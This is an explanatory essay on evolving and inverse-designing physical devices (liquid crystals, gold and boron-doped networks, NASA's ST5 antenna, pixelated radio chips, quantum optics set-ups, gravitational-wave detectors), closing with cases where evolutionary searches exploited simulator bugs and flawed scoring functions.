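Harding, Miller and Rietman describe the set-up in another paper with the same main title. The board had 64 contacts to the display, and switches could join each contact to any of eight outside lines or leave it unconnected. One line carried the input tone, one led to the measuring equipment and one was earthed. The other five held voltages between −10 and +10 volts. The genotype therefore consisted of 64 numbers for the connections and five for the voltages. The display had more than 200 connectors, so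 many of the board's contacts touched several of them at once. The researchers knew neither the display's internal structure nor its electrical properties.

The task was a looser version of Thompson's. The output had to stay below 0.1 volts for a 100 Hz tone and above 0.1 volts for a 5 kHz tone, and the score was the percentage of measurements on the correct side of that threshold. Each run had 40 candidates and at most 100 generations of about a minute each, so it took under two hours.

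Some runs failed, though Harding and colleagues do not say how many. They also give no temperature, so they presumably worked at room temperature. The output of the successful circuit they show was unsteady but right most of the time. A working configuration failed when they reloaded it, but the behaviour returned after the population containing it had evolved for another two or three generations. The 69 numbers evidently did not fix everything that affected the circuit's behaviour, and the team could not tell whether the instability came from the liquid crystal or from some other part of the equipment.

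The researchers assumed that capacitance inside the display was filtering the tones. They thought the capacitance of the board's switches, about 20 picofarads, was too small to matter, and a rough calculation supports this. Through one of the board's 4,700-ohm protective resistors, a capacitance of 20 picofarads charges in about a tenth of a microsecond, whereas each high stretch of the 5 kHz tone lasts 100 microseconds. But the researchers acknowledged that they had not yet proved that the liquid crystal was responsible at all.

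Harding and colleagues also wrote that with physical matter, "if a solution can be found then we will find it", which is hard to reconcile with their failed runs. Their other prediction, that evolution would exploit the medium "in ways we may not even imagine", described a kind of strategy without specifying any particular one. In later work on logic gates, Harding and Miller similarly favoured unfamiliar materials because these might leave more room for unconventional solutions.

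### Gold particles near absolute zero

Researchers at the University of Twente in the Netherlands tried a material whose basic physics they knew much better. *Evolution of a designless nanoparticle network into reconfigurable Boolean logic* (Bose, Lawrence and colleagues, 2015) used a disordered patch of gold particles, each 20 nanometres (billionths of a metre) across, with insulating molecules between them.

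Each particle acts as a single-electron transistor. An electron on a piece of metal this small repels the next one, so current flows only if the surrounding voltages supply enough energy to overcome the repulsion. The output therefore does not rise in proportion to the input, and a small change in a control voltage can alter it greatly. Heat can also supply the energy, which makes the effect less distinct, so the team cooled the network to about 0.3 K.

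The network contained up to 100 particles and had nine connections, of which two were inputs, one was the output and six carried the control voltages that formed the genotype. Phys.org's *Researchers use disordered matter for computation, evolving breakthrough nanoparticle Boolean logic network* (2015) says that for each logic gate the algorithm almost always found suitable voltages in fewer than 200 generations, which took about an hour. Physics Today's *Clump of gold nanoparticles acts as energy efficient logic gates* adds that another set of voltages made the network add two bits. Bose and colleagues estimated that a conventional circuit that could switch between all these gates would need about ten transistors.

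No two such networks have the same arrangement of particles, so voltages found for one would probably not suit another. Thompson had tried to solve this by evolving one circuit that worked on several chips. Bose and colleagues accepted the differences and relied on the search to adapt to each device. A manufacturer using this approach would not need to make identical devices, but would have to run a search on each one.

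The researchers deliberately sought effects that designers exclude, such as cross-talk between wires. "We look for novel physical processes to be exploitable for computation," Celestine Lawrence said in the University of Twente's *Evolving networks to have intelligence realized at nanoscale (ENTHIRAN)* (2018). The experiments treated the material as a black box, according to *A simulation tool for evolving functionalities in disordered nanoparticle networks*, and the researchers did not try to work out how the current would flow.

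### Boron atoms in silicon

The Twente group then switched to silicon and made a device that worked at room temperature. Chen, van Gelder and colleagues described it in *Classification with a disordered dopant-atom network in silicon* (2020). The silicon contained scattered boron atoms. Chip makers routinely add such impurities, called dopants, but in higher concentrations. The boron atoms in this device were so sparse that electrons had to hop from one to the next, which circuit designers prefer to avoid, as the University of Twente's *Brain-like network uses disorder to detect order* (2020) explains. The active area was 300 nanometres across, held about 100 boron atoms and used about a millionth of a watt.

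The device had eight electrodes. For a logic gate, two carried the inputs, five held control voltages and one gave the output current. Tertilt, Mensing and colleagues (2023), in *Critical nonlinear aspects of hopping transport for reconfigurable logic*, give the fitness function:

F = m / (√MSE + k|c|)

The computer measures the output current for the four input pairs 00, 10, 01 and 11, then fits the line I = mG + c, where G is 1 if the gate should output 1 for that pair and 0 if not. The terms then have simple meanings:

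- c is the average current for the pairs that should give 0.
- m is the gap between that average and the average current for the pairs that should give 1.
- MSE is the average squared distance of the four currents from the fitted values.
- k is 0.01, which slightly penalises a large background current.

An AND gate should give a high current only when both inputs are 1. Currents of 1, 1, 1 and 5 give m = 4, c = 1 and no error, so F = 400. Currents of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 5 have the same averages, but F falls to about 11.

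Chen and colleagues obtained all the logic gates, at temperatures up to room temperature, although these devices were still normally run at 77 K, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They then used four electrodes as inputs, which left three for control, and evolved filters that responded to particular patterns of four 0s and 1s. A simple classifier recognised handwritten digits substantially better from images processed with these filters than from the raw images.

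The dopant device was also more dependable than the liquid crystal. *Dopant Network Processing Units* (2020) reports that the device did its task again when the researchers reapplied the same control voltages, even if they had switched it off in between.

### Explaining the gates afterwards

A physical account of the dopant gates came after the gates themselves. In *Hopping-Transport Mechanism for Reconfigurable Logic in Disordered Dopant Networks*, researchers simulated individual electrons hopping between atoms and evolved logic gates in the simulation. The results agreed very well with the experiments. In the version that Tertilt and colleagues describe, the rate of a hop that needs extra energy is:

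rate = ν<sub>0</sub> × e<sup>−2r/a − ΔE/kT</sup>

Here ν<sub>0</sub> is a constant, r is the distance between the atoms, a is about 5 nanometres for boron in silicon, ΔE is the energy the electron has to gain, and T is the temperature. The symbol k is now Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Another 5 nanometres of distance makes a hop about seven times rarer. A control voltage changes ΔE. Raising ΔE by a hundredth of an electronvolt makes the hop about 4.5 times rarer at 77 K, but reduces the rate by only a third at room temperature. The same voltages therefore have less influence over where the current goes at room temperature.

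Tertilt and colleagues used simulations to work out why some gates are harder to find. They tried 10,000 random sets of control voltages and found that XOR gates, which output 1 when exactly one input is 1, turned up less often than AND gates. To measure how far the effect of one input depends on the other, they used:

X = ¼ (I<sub>11</sub> − I<sub>10</sub> − I<sub>01</sub> + I<sub>00</sub>)

X is zero if the effects of the two inputs add up. Ideal AND currents of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give X = ¼, and each input also raises the current on average. Ideal XOR currents of 0, 1, 1 and 0 give X = −½, and neither input has any average effect, because raising it increases the current when the other input is low and reduces it when the other is high. An XOR gate therefore needs a strong interaction between the inputs and almost no average effect from either one.

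Mensing, van der Wiel and Heuer (2023) also simulated the gold networks in *A kinetic Monte Carlo Approach for Boolean Logic Functionality*, using established single-electron physics to model logic gates. They found that extra electrodes help and that the electrodes' distance from the output matters a great deal.

In both Twente materials, the search used physics that was already known. The researchers had picked the materials for that physics, so their forecast was narrower than the Sussex group's list of stray effects. They had expected electrons to hop between boron atoms and the response to be nonlinear. They let the algorithm choose the voltages, and so the paths the current took. The simulations show how such a device can work, but they used random arrangements of atoms, not a map of the atoms in a real device.

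These explanations cover small tasks. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* notes that most successes in the field involved small problems or simple functions such as logic gates. It adds that even the outputs for inputs used during the search are doubtful until someone checks each one. An experimenter can check all four input pairs of a gate in seconds, but nobody can check every possible image of a handwritten digit.

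### Training a model of the device

A gradient gives a search more information than a score alone, because it shows how the score would change with a small change in each voltage, so the computer can adjust all of them at once in the right direction. Engineers can calculate a gradient if they have equations for the device. The Twente group had only measurements, so it made a model from those, as described in *A deep learning approach to realize functionality*. *Dopant Network Processing Units* gives the details of a later version:

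1. Apply many combinations of voltages to the device and record the output currents, 4.5 million in all.
2. Train an ordinary neural network to predict the current from the seven voltages. Its typical error was 0.35 per cent of the device's output range.
3. Freeze that network and use its gradients to adjust only the control voltages, until the predicted output does the task.
4. Apply those voltages to the real device and test it.

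The method brings back the reality gap, the difference between a design's behaviour in simulation and its behaviour when built. In one test, the device had to separate points in a central disc from points in a ring around it, with a gap of only 6.25 millivolts between them. The best of 1,000 attempts in the model reached about 85 per cent accuracy, but the real device reached 77 per cent on test data. Using the same device five times in a small network, with different control voltages each time, raised the figure to 94 per cent. The researchers added random noise to the model during training so that voltages that worked only under perfect conditions would score badly. Thompson had varied the temperature and the chip for the same reason.

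Such a model can predict the output without explaining the physics. Like a simulator, it limits what the search can exploit, in this case to the effects of the seven voltages. But if some outside influence had been present throughout the measurements, the model's predictions would have included its effect, and voltages chosen using the model might not produce the intended output once that influence was gone.

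### Training the device itself

Other researchers get gradients directly from the hardware. *Multiplexed gradient descent* (2023) describes a model-free method in which the hardware varies every parameter slightly, each at its own frequency, and records how the overall error varies. Multiplying that record by one parameter's variation and averaging over time cancels the effects of the others, which leaves an estimate of that parameter's gradient. The estimate approaches the exact gradient as the variations shrink and the averaging time grows. Like intrinsic evolution, this method can use any physical effect that changes the score, including an accidental one.

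Some methods need to know a little about the physics. *Training of photonic neural networks through in situ backpropagation* (2018) proposed sending light backwards through an optical network and measuring how it interferes with the forward light, which gives the gradients for all the adjustable parts at once. *Lock-in EP* (2026) applies a method called equilibrium propagation to networks of oscillators that settle into a stable state. The hardware settles once freely and once with a slight nudge of size β towards the correct answer. For a connection of strength W, the gradient of the error L is:

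∂L/∂W = lim<sub>β→0</sub> (1/β) × [∂E/∂W (nudged) − ∂E/∂W (free)]

Here E is the network's energy. The formula holds whatever route the oscillators take to the stable state, so nobody has to model their motion. But it assumes that the hardware has such an energy and that someone can measure how the energy depends on each connection.

In *Training of Physical Neural Networks*, Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) review these methods as physical neural networks, which are neural-like networks that compute with the properties of physical systems. They ask whether such hardware could one day be used to train AI models 1,000 times larger than current ones. Work on dopant devices is much smaller in scale. A network of ten such devices recognised over 96 per cent of handwritten digits, but only in simulation.

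Researchers still used quite different training methods in 2026. *Training deep physical neural networks with local physical information bottleneck* (2026) proposes a local method, while *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection* (2026) continues to use trained models of room-temperature silicon devices. In the second study, training also determines which electrodes receive the inputs and which receive the control voltages, a choice experimenters had previously made by hand.

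Some applications hardly search for useful settings of the material. In most of the experiments in *In-Materia Speech Recognition* (2024), the researchers set the dopant devices' control voltages at random. The devices processed the sound, and a separate classifier then identified it. Each device used about two billionths of a watt while idle. Recognising speech, like distinguishing Thompson's tones, requires a circuit that responds to changes over time, so the researchers added an ordinary capacitor outside the device.

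## Antennas, radio chips and physics experiments designed in simulation

Searches that run in a simulator can use only the physics it models, unlike the searches on Thompson's chip and in the gold particles. Simulated searches have still produced an antenna that looks like a bent paper clip, chip layouts that look like QR codes, and optical experiments that physicists struggled to understand.

The researchers already knew the physical laws that these designs rely on, but had not worked out what those laws imply for one particular arrangement of wire, metal or mirrors among an enormous number of possible ones. A design can be surprising in its shape, its operating principle or its performance without being surprising in the other two.

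### A bent wire for three small satellites

NASA's Space Technology 5 mission used three satellites, each about half a metre across, to measure how solar activity affects the Earth's magnetic surroundings. Each had one antenna on top and another underneath. The mission managers hired a contractor to design the antennas by conventional methods, while a team including Jason Lohn of NASA's Ames Research Center tried an evolutionary algorithm. Linden, Hornby and colleagues described the work in 2006, the year of the launch.

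The antenna had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit inside a cylinder about 15 cm high and 15 cm across. It also had to meet two electrical requirements:

- Gain measures how strongly an antenna transmits or receives in a given direction. At every angle between 40 and 80 degrees from the satellite's axis, all the way round, it had to be at least 0 dBic, the level of an ideal antenna that radiates circularly polarised waves equally in every direction.
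- The voltage standing wave ratio, or VSWR, shows how much of a signal bounces back where the cable meets the antenna. It had to be below 1.2 at the transmitting frequency of 8,470 MHz and below 1.5 at the receiving frequency of about 7,209 MHz.

An antenna with a ratio of S reflects a fraction ((S − 1)/(S + 1))<sup>2</sup> of the power, so these limits allowed losses of up to about 0.8 per cent and 4 per cent.

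The genotype was a tree of instructions for building an antenna out of wire. The instruction "forward" adds a straight piece of a given length, and the next piece starts at its far end. Three other instructions rotate the direction of the next piece about the x, y or z axis. Construction starts with a vertical feed wire 0.4 cm long. The sequence "forward 1 cm, rotate 90 degrees about the x axis, forward 1 cm" would lengthen this wire and then add a horizontal piece. The wire forks wherever the tree forks.

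With this encoding, a mutation to one early angle moves everything beyond it, so a small change to the genotype can produce a very different antenna. A designer who adjusts the dimensions of a standard shape, by contrast, always gets another version of that shape.

In the first experiments, the instructions described a single arm, and the program added three copies, turned by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The engineers had chosen this four-armed form from past experience with wire antennas, so the search determined only how the arms bent.

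### Scoring an antenna angle by angle

The first fitness function multiplied three terms, and a lower total was better:

F = VSWR term × gain error × gain outliers

The first term strongly rewarded lowering the VSWR until it was within the limits, rewarded further reductions less, and gave no reward for reductions below 1.1. The gain error measured how far the simulated gain fell short across a grid of directions 5 degrees apart. The outlier term depended on how many of those directions had a gain below the minimum. Because the terms are multiplied, halving any one halves the total.

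During the first antenna's flight tests, the mission moved to a much lower orbit. The antenna now also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic, about a third of the ideal antenna's level, at angles within 40 degrees of the axis. The four-armed design could not provide this because its matching arms carry currents in opposite horizontal directions, so their signals cancel along the axis.

The team switched to a single arm and banned forks, because branching antennas had been hard to build precisely enough. The satellites spun about 40 times a minute, so the team replaced the outlier term with one that penalised gain that varied around the axis. It also rewrote the gain error so that each angle had its own target, a lower danger level and a weight:

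- If the gain reached the target, there was no penalty.
- Between the danger level and the target, each decibel of shortfall cost 1 point.
- Below the danger level, each further decibel cost 3 points.

For most angles the target was 2 dBic and the danger level was 0, so a gain of 1 dBic added 1 penalty point and a gain of −1 dBic added 5. At the higher frequency, the weights made a shortfall 70 degrees from the axis count ten times as much as the same shortfall near the axis. Instead of drawing the antenna, the engineers had to specify in detail what they wanted from it, which was possible because they understood what the satellites needed.

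The computer took about ten hours to produce the original design, according to SpaceNews, and the redesign took less than a month, including changes to the software. The satellites launched on 22 March 2006 with the new antenna, which worked throughout the mission. Linden and colleagues called it the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

### How good was it, and did anyone understand it?

The contractor had designed a quadrifilar helix, an antenna made of four wires wound in a spiral. The evolutionary team compared it with the evolved antenna on a mock-up of the satellite. Two helices gave an efficiency of 38 per cent, one helix and one evolved antenna gave 80 per cent, and two evolved antennas gave 93 per cent. The evolved antenna did not need the helix's phasing circuit, which splits the signal and shifts its timing between the wires. It took about three person-months of work, compared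 with five for the helix.

These are good results, but the team that evolved the antenna made the comparison itself, and with only one conventional design. A different contractor might have come closer. The success did not depend on the wire-building instructions, however. Hornby, Lohn and Linden (2011), in *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, described a second algorithm that encoded an antenna as a plain list of numbers. The team built the best antenna from each algorithm, and both outperformed the contractor's.

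The antenna's shape surprised people most, and Linden and colleagues thought an expert would be unlikely to come up with it. Its working principle was ordinary. Physicists have understood for more than a century how currents in a bent wire produce radio waves, and the simulator could calculate the result for any wire.

Even so, an engineer cannot briefly explain each bend, in the way that one can explain why a helix has four wires. Straightening a bend in the simulator and seeing how the gain changes gives an accurate account of what the bend does, but only for that antenna. The tone detector was much harder to explain, because its simulation did not work at all.

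The same team evolved an antenna for a planned relay satellite, TDRS-C, which was to carry an array of 46 identical elements. The engineers chose the general form, a row of crossed rods, and the genotype listed the rods' sizes and spacings. About 150 evolutionary runs tested up to 50,000 designs each. A simpler search then made random changes to the best design from each run to improve it, testing up to 100,000 variants per design. The 23 best results went through another round. In total, the process could simulate about 25 million antennas, roughly a hundred times as many designs as Thompson tested on his chip.

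Only one of the 23 finalists exceeded the specification. The researchers knew that simulation is never completely accurate, so they had set the gain target in the fitness function a quarter of a decibel above the mission's requirement, as a small allowance for this reality gap. They adjusted the winner in a second, more accurate simulator and then built it, and the measurements largely agreed with the simulation. The mission managers were to decide whether to fly it.

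The ST5 antenna also passed its laboratory tests, so in both cases the simulation was accurate enough. Hornby, Globus and colleagues (2006) expected the approach to succeed wherever engineers have simulators that are fast, accurate and capable enough. Wire antennas meet this condition unusually well because they are a few pieces of metal in empty space.

### Patterns of metal that work as circuits

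Radio chips are harder to simulate quickly. At tens of gigahertz, the shape of a piece of metal on a chip affects the signal that passes through it. Engineers describe this effect with scattering parameters, which give how much of a signal entering at one connection point comes out at each of the others and how its phase shifts. A designer normally picks a familiar form, such as a coil or a transmission line, and adjusts its dimensions until the parameters are right.

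Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University starts from the scattering parameters it wants and has a computer look for a pattern of metal that produces them, an approach known as inverse design. The pattern is a grid of small squares, or pixels, each with or without metal. Even a grid of 17 by 17 pixels allows 2<sup>289</sup> patterns, or about 10<sup>87</sup>. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, as USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) points out in discussing the same problem.

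To find the exact effect of a pattern, a simulator has to solve Maxwell's equations, the laws of electromagnetism, for the whole structure. This takes too long to repeat for every candidate. In *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), the group trained a neural network to predict the scattering parameters of any flat pattern, and the search used these predictions in place of the simulator.

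The search relied on a network that approximated a simulator, which itself only approximated the real chip. To check the result, the group built an amplifier for frequencies from 30 to 100 GHz. The metal pattern that connected the amplifier to its output looked almost random. At full power the amplifier produced about 47 to 89 milliwatts from 30 to 94 GHz, and 16 to 24.7 per cent of the electrical power it drew became additional signal power. The wide frequency range was impressive because amplifiers usually work well over a much narrower one.

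Karahan, Liu and colleagues from the same group extended the method in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. They designed structures with several connection points, including some that radiate like antennas, and combined them with transistors into complete circuits. They reported that the method produced a design in minutes.

### What "cannot understand" means here

In Princeton's announcement of this work, Sengupta said that humans cannot really understand the shapes, but that the shapes can work better (Sullivan, 2025, *AI slashes cost and time for chip design*). Sengupta also said that the method had pitfalls that human designers still needed to correct.

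The first remark is easy to overstate. People cannot divide the pixel pattern into parts with separate jobs, but the kind of physics at work in the metal is known, and anyone with a simulator can calculate where the currents flow. In a conventional layout, an engineer can point to a coil and say that it cancels the capacitance of a transistor, whereas in a pixel pattern most of the metal may contribute a little to everything. The neural network approximates the solution for the whole pattern, so the search doesn't need the separate parts that human designers rely on.

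Accounts of the group's results differ on how the circuits compare with human designs. Electronics For You wrote that the fabricated circuits matched those of experienced engineers and outperformed them in some cases. Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which relays an article Sengupta wrote for *IEEE Spectrum*, went further, saying the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Both claims could be true of different chips, but the first is the safer summary. In both accounts, the circuits' shape and performance were unexpected, but the principle was familiar.

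The group has since automated more of the design process. In the 2023 amplifier, the search designed the metal for a circuit whose general plan was already fixed. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) added a program that also chooses the plan. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out choices and learns which lead to high scores. Inverse design then supplies the metal patterns that join the parts, and the result is a file ready for a chip factory. The group built and measured chips designed this way. A related conference paper, *AI-Enabled Design Space Discovery and End-to-End Synthesis for RFICs with Reinforcement Learning*, covered amplifiers working between 30 and 120 GHz. Princeton University (2025) announced in August that it would lead a national effort to design wireless chips with such methods.

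A group at the University of Southern California designs chips without a neural network. Its algorithms make guided random changes and test each candidate with a full simulation, so they need no training examples. The designs use several of a chip's metal layers, whereas the early Princeton work used one. USC Viterbi, the university's engineering school, says that the resulting chips perform better and are much smaller, and calls the designs "quasi uninterpretable". These are the university's claims about its own researchers' work, but they suggest that guided random search, like neural networks, can produce strange shapes.

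Live Science's *'Beyond human intuition'* reported in 2026 that researchers had used the same backwards approach to design three light-guiding components for optical chips, and had then built them. One was a mirror about 11 micrometres long that reflected up to 98.5 per cent of the light. The researchers limited how sharply the algorithm could curve the structures so that a factory could make them. Toby Bi of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light said that the search often finds a structure that no human would have drawn. The mirror's purpose is still easy to understand, even if its shape is strange.

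### One pixel can change the response

A network trained on examples can be wrong about patterns unlike those in its training data, and a search may end up at exactly those patterns. Saha, Newell and colleagues (2026), in *K-TRAIL*, warned that errors in a learned model can lead an optimiser to choose structures that fail in a full simulation. In their example of two interleaved metal strips, one extra pixel substantially changed how much of the signal got through. A network that interpolates smoothly between its training examples may well miss such a jump.

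Suppose the network's predicted scores are slightly too high for some patterns and slightly too low for others. A pattern picked at random will have a typical error, but the pattern with the highest predicted score is likely to have been overestimated, because overestimation helped put it at the top. This matters more as the search compares more candidates, so average accuracy measured on random patterns can give false confidence in the winner.

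K-TRAIL, the method that gave the paper its name, keeps the full simulator in the loop. It begins with a diffusion model, a kind of neural network that turns random noise into a layout in many small steps. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Start several layouts from different noise and let the model remove some of it.
2. At a few chosen steps, have the model predict each finished layout and simulate the predictions.
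3. Work out from the whole group how differences in layout go with differences in response.
4. Shift each layout in the direction that should reduce its error, then continue removing noise.
5. Simulate the finished layouts and keep the one closest to the target.

The shift in step 4 uses a formula from weather forecasting and other fields, known as an ensemble Kalman update:

new x = x + ρ K (y − z), where K = C<sub>xz</sub> (C<sub>zz</sub> + σ<sup>2</sup>I)<sup>−1</sup>

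Here x is a predicted layout, z is its simulated response and y is the response the designer wants. C<sub>xz</sub> measures how layout and response vary together across the group, and C<sub>zz</sub> measures how the responses vary among themselves. The number ρ sets the strength of the correction, I is the identity matrix, and σ allows for some tolerance.

For example, the layout and the response might each be a single number. If layouts that are larger by 0.1 have responses that are higher by 0.2, K is about 0.5. If ρ is 1 and the tolerance is negligible, a layout whose response is 0.4 too low should then grow by 0.2. K comes from the differences between the candidates, so nobody has to differentiate Maxwell's equations or look inside the simulator.

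Saha and colleagues also stressed that many different layouts can have nearly the same scattering response, and they wanted to find ones that could be manufactured and interpreted. A tidier pattern may therefore work nearly as well as one that looks like a QR code, and the search may have returned the untidy one because untidy patterns are far more numerous. An odd shape is then weak evidence that the task requires something people cannot understand.

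### Quantum experiments assembled from a box of parts

The antennas and chip layouts designed in simulation have new shapes but work by known principles. The physicist Mario Krenn used a computer to search for new physics experiments, and one result led him and his colleagues to a technique that others could use.

Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, introduced a program called Melvin. It looked for ways to produce particular entangled states of photons, the particles of light. When particles are entangled, measurements on them give linked results that no separate description of each particle can account for. One target was this state of three photons:

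(|000⟩ + |111⟩ + |222⟩) / √3

Each digit gives the level of one photon, for example how strongly its wavefront twists. If one photon is found at level 2, the other two will be as well. Physicists had made such states with two levels but had no experiment for making them with three.

Melvin's toolbox contained ordinary laboratory parts such as beam splitters, mirrors and holograms. The program placed parts at random in the paths of the photons, calculated the resulting quantum state and checked whether it had the required entanglement. If it did, the program removed any parts that made no difference. It could also add a useful arrangement to the toolbox as a single new part. Later searches could then add that arrangement in one step, rather than having to choose several parts correctly by chance.

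The successful set-ups arranged standard parts in unfamiliar, asymmetric ways, which Krenn and colleagues said were hard to understand intuitively. Because the parts were standard, other physicists could check the set-ups with pen and paper and build them. Erhard, Malik and colleagues created the three-level state in the laboratory by a method that Melvin had inspired, but they had to develop a new, brighter source of photons to do it (*Experimental Greenberger–Horne–Zeilinger entanglement beyond qubits*, 2018).

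### Entanglement by path identity

One of Melvin's solutions contained an idea that the program's makers had not supplied. Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2017) explained the idea in *Entanglement by Path Identity* and said they had discovered it by analysing the program's output.

The simplest version uses two crystals, one behind the other. When a laser shines through both, either crystal occasionally turns some of the laser light into a pair of photons. The laser is weak, so two pairs almost never appear together. Both crystals make the same kind of pair, with each photon at level 0, and these pairs are not entangled.

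The experimenters direct the photons from the first crystal through the second one, so that a pair leaves along the same two paths wherever it came from. Between the crystals they place a device that raises each photon by one level. A pair from the first crystal therefore emerges as |1,1⟩ and a pair from the second as |0,0⟩. Nothing about the paths or timing shows which crystal a pair came from. In quantum mechanics, possibilities that nothing can tell apart in this way combine, and the result is:

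(|0,0⟩ + |1,1⟩) / √2

This state is entangled, although neither crystal produces entanglement. Adding a third crystal and another device gives the state a third term. The same method can entangle more than two photons.

The search used only standard quantum theory, and part of the idea already existed. In 1991 Zou, Wang and Mandel had overlapped the path of one photon from each of two crystals and found that this affected whether the partner photons could interfere. But nobody had turned the overlap into a general way to produce entanglement. This surprise was therefore the principle, or at least what it could do, rather than the shape of the apparatus.

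It is also the clearest example of people understanding a computer's design afterwards. The program found one arrangement that passed its test, without any concept of "path identity". The physicists then worked out why the arrangement succeeded and what else would work for the same reason, which let them design new experiments without a search. Kysela, Erhard and colleagues (2020), in *Path identity as a source of high-dimensional entanglement*, built a source of this kind and used it to entangle pairs of photons with three levels each.

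This sort of understanding is easier with optical experiments. Melvin's solutions had relatively few parts, each with an exact and simple effect, and the program had already removed the unnecessary ones. A pattern of several hundred pixels that all influence one another is much harder to understand.

### Gravitational-wave detectors that exist only on paper

Krenn later applied a similar approach to much larger instruments, gravitational-wave detectors. Gravitational waves stretch and squeeze space by tiny amounts as they pass. To detect them, the LIGO observatories in the United States split a laser beam, send the halves along two arms 4 kilometres long and compare them when they return. Krenn worked with the LIGO physicists Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari to find out whether other arrangements of lasers and mirrors would be more sensitive. They published the results in 2025 as *Digital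 Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*.

Melvin had added and removed parts one at a time. For the detectors, the researchers started with a large grid of possible parts and let an algorithm adjust continuous quantities such as distances, laser powers and how much light each mirror reflects. Because these quantities were continuous, the algorithm could follow gradients, and it could in effect remove a mirror by reducing its reflectivity to zero. The researchers also imposed realistic limits, for example on laser power.

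In simulation, the best designs were more sensitive than the best previously known ones. They increased the volume of space in which a detector could detect certain events by up to 50 times, which corresponds to a range about 3.7 times as long, since volume grows with the cube of distance. The 50-fold gain applies only to the design and type of signal that improved most. The researchers published 50 of the designs as a "detector zoo" for other physicists to study.

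Adhikari told *Quanta Magazine* that the early results were a mess, with no sense of symmetry (Ananthaswamy 2025, *AI Comes Up with Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work.*). Even after the team had simplified them, it took months to understand one of the tricks, which was to add a three-kilometre ring in which light circulated before it reached the detector. The team concluded that the ring probably reduced quantum noise in a way that Russian physicists had worked out in theory decades earlier but nobody had pursued in an experiment.

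If that explanation is right, experts in the field could have foreseen the kind of strategy, because it was already in the literature, but they had not thought of using it in this arrangement. Krenn and his colleagues also said they had found new physics ideas in some of the designs. It would be more cautious to call these new ways to combine known effects, since the simulator contained no unknown ones. In this case, people were surprised first by the shape, then by the predicted performance, and by the principle only after they had explained it.

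The word "work" in the article's title fits some of Krenn's projects better than others. Another of his programs found a simpler way to entangle photons that had never interacted, and physicists in China built that experiment successfully. Nobody has built any of the new gravitational-wave detectors. A full-size one would be a project on the scale of LIGO, and a simplified model may underestimate the effects of thermal noise, vibrations and imperfect mirrors. Physicists can test a single new part, such as the ring, on a smaller scale. They can also recalculate a whole design with independent software, which is the easiest way to check that its sensitivity doesn't come from a mistake in the simulator.

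## Errors in simulators and scoring programs that searches have used

The antennas and chip layouts worked when people built them because the simulators behind them were accurate enough. If a simulator contains an error, designs that benefit from the error also score well, and the score doesn't distinguish them from good designs. A mistake in the scoring program has the same effect. These designs are evaluator exploits, like Layzell's radio circuits, but in software. They are often easier to explain than the hardware cases because someone can read the code and find the mistake.

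### Free energy from rounding off time

In 1994 Karl Sims published a set of virtual creatures whose jointed-block bodies and control systems evolved together in a simulated world. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, some of his early swimmers moved impossibly fast because of the way the simulator calculated motion.

A simulator cannot follow motion continuously. The simplest approach, known as Euler's method, works out the forces and velocities at one moment, assumes that they stay the same for a short time, and moves everything accordingly. This introduces a small error at every step. For a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, the error is easy to calculate:

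energy after a step = energy before it × (1 + (ωΔt)<sup>2</sup>)

Here Δt is the length of the time step and ω is the angular frequency, which is higher when the weight bounces faster. A real weight on such a spring would keep the same energy forever, but the simulated weight gains a little energy at every step. With steps of 0.01 seconds, a weight that takes 6.3 seconds to bounce once gains about 6 per cent per bounce. One that bounces ten times as fast gains about 87 per cent per bounce, so its energy nearly doubles every 0.63 seconds.

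Sims's simulator for evolving creatures also used Euler's method and had the same weakness as the simulation of a weight on a spring. The errors hardly mattered for ordinary movements but built up for fast ones. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very quickly, and the extra energy from the errors drove them through the water. A mistake in the collision code also threw a creature into the air if it knocked the corners of two of its body parts together in a certain way. Once the errors were fixed, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

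Nick Cheney and his colleagues later had a similar problem with simulated soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator set the length of its time steps automatically. It used short steps for robots with many cells, which it treated as less stable, and long steps for robots with few cells. Evolution then produced robots with very few cells. During a long step, their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them out with an upward force, and the repeated pushes made the robots vibrate and drift rapidly across the ground.

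A cell falling at 1 metre per second sinks 1 millimetre into the ground in a time step of a thousandth of a second, and 1 centimetre in a step of a hundredth. If the upward force acts like a spring, the energy it gives back is proportional to the square of the depth, so the longer step supplies a hundred times as much. The researchers had let a robot's size determine the time step, which unintentionally allowed the search to change the accuracy of the physics. They raised the minimum size, added damping where a robot touched the ground, and changed how the simulator chose its steps.

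### Scores that rewarded the wrong thing

In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft catches a cable, and the software controls the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but almost perfect solutions appeared nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the algorithm, so he began to suspect the simulator.

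The simulator stored the force on the aircraft as a number of limited size, which returns to zero after its highest value. In 16 bits, for example, the highest value is 65,535 and the next is 0. Software that braked with enormous force could exceed this limit, and the simulator then recorded no force. Because the score rewarded low stress on the aircraft and the pilot, such braking could earn full marks.

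A score can also reward the wrong behaviour when the simulator is accurate. Peter Krcah wanted to evolve creatures that jumped as high as possible, and first measured the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached. Some of the winners were tall towers that never moved. He then measured how high above the ground the block that had started lowest rose. Some very tall creatures now seemed to jump nearly ten times as high as the earlier ones. When Krcah watched them, he saw that each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked off, fell head first and somersaulted, which swung the foot of the pole high into the air.

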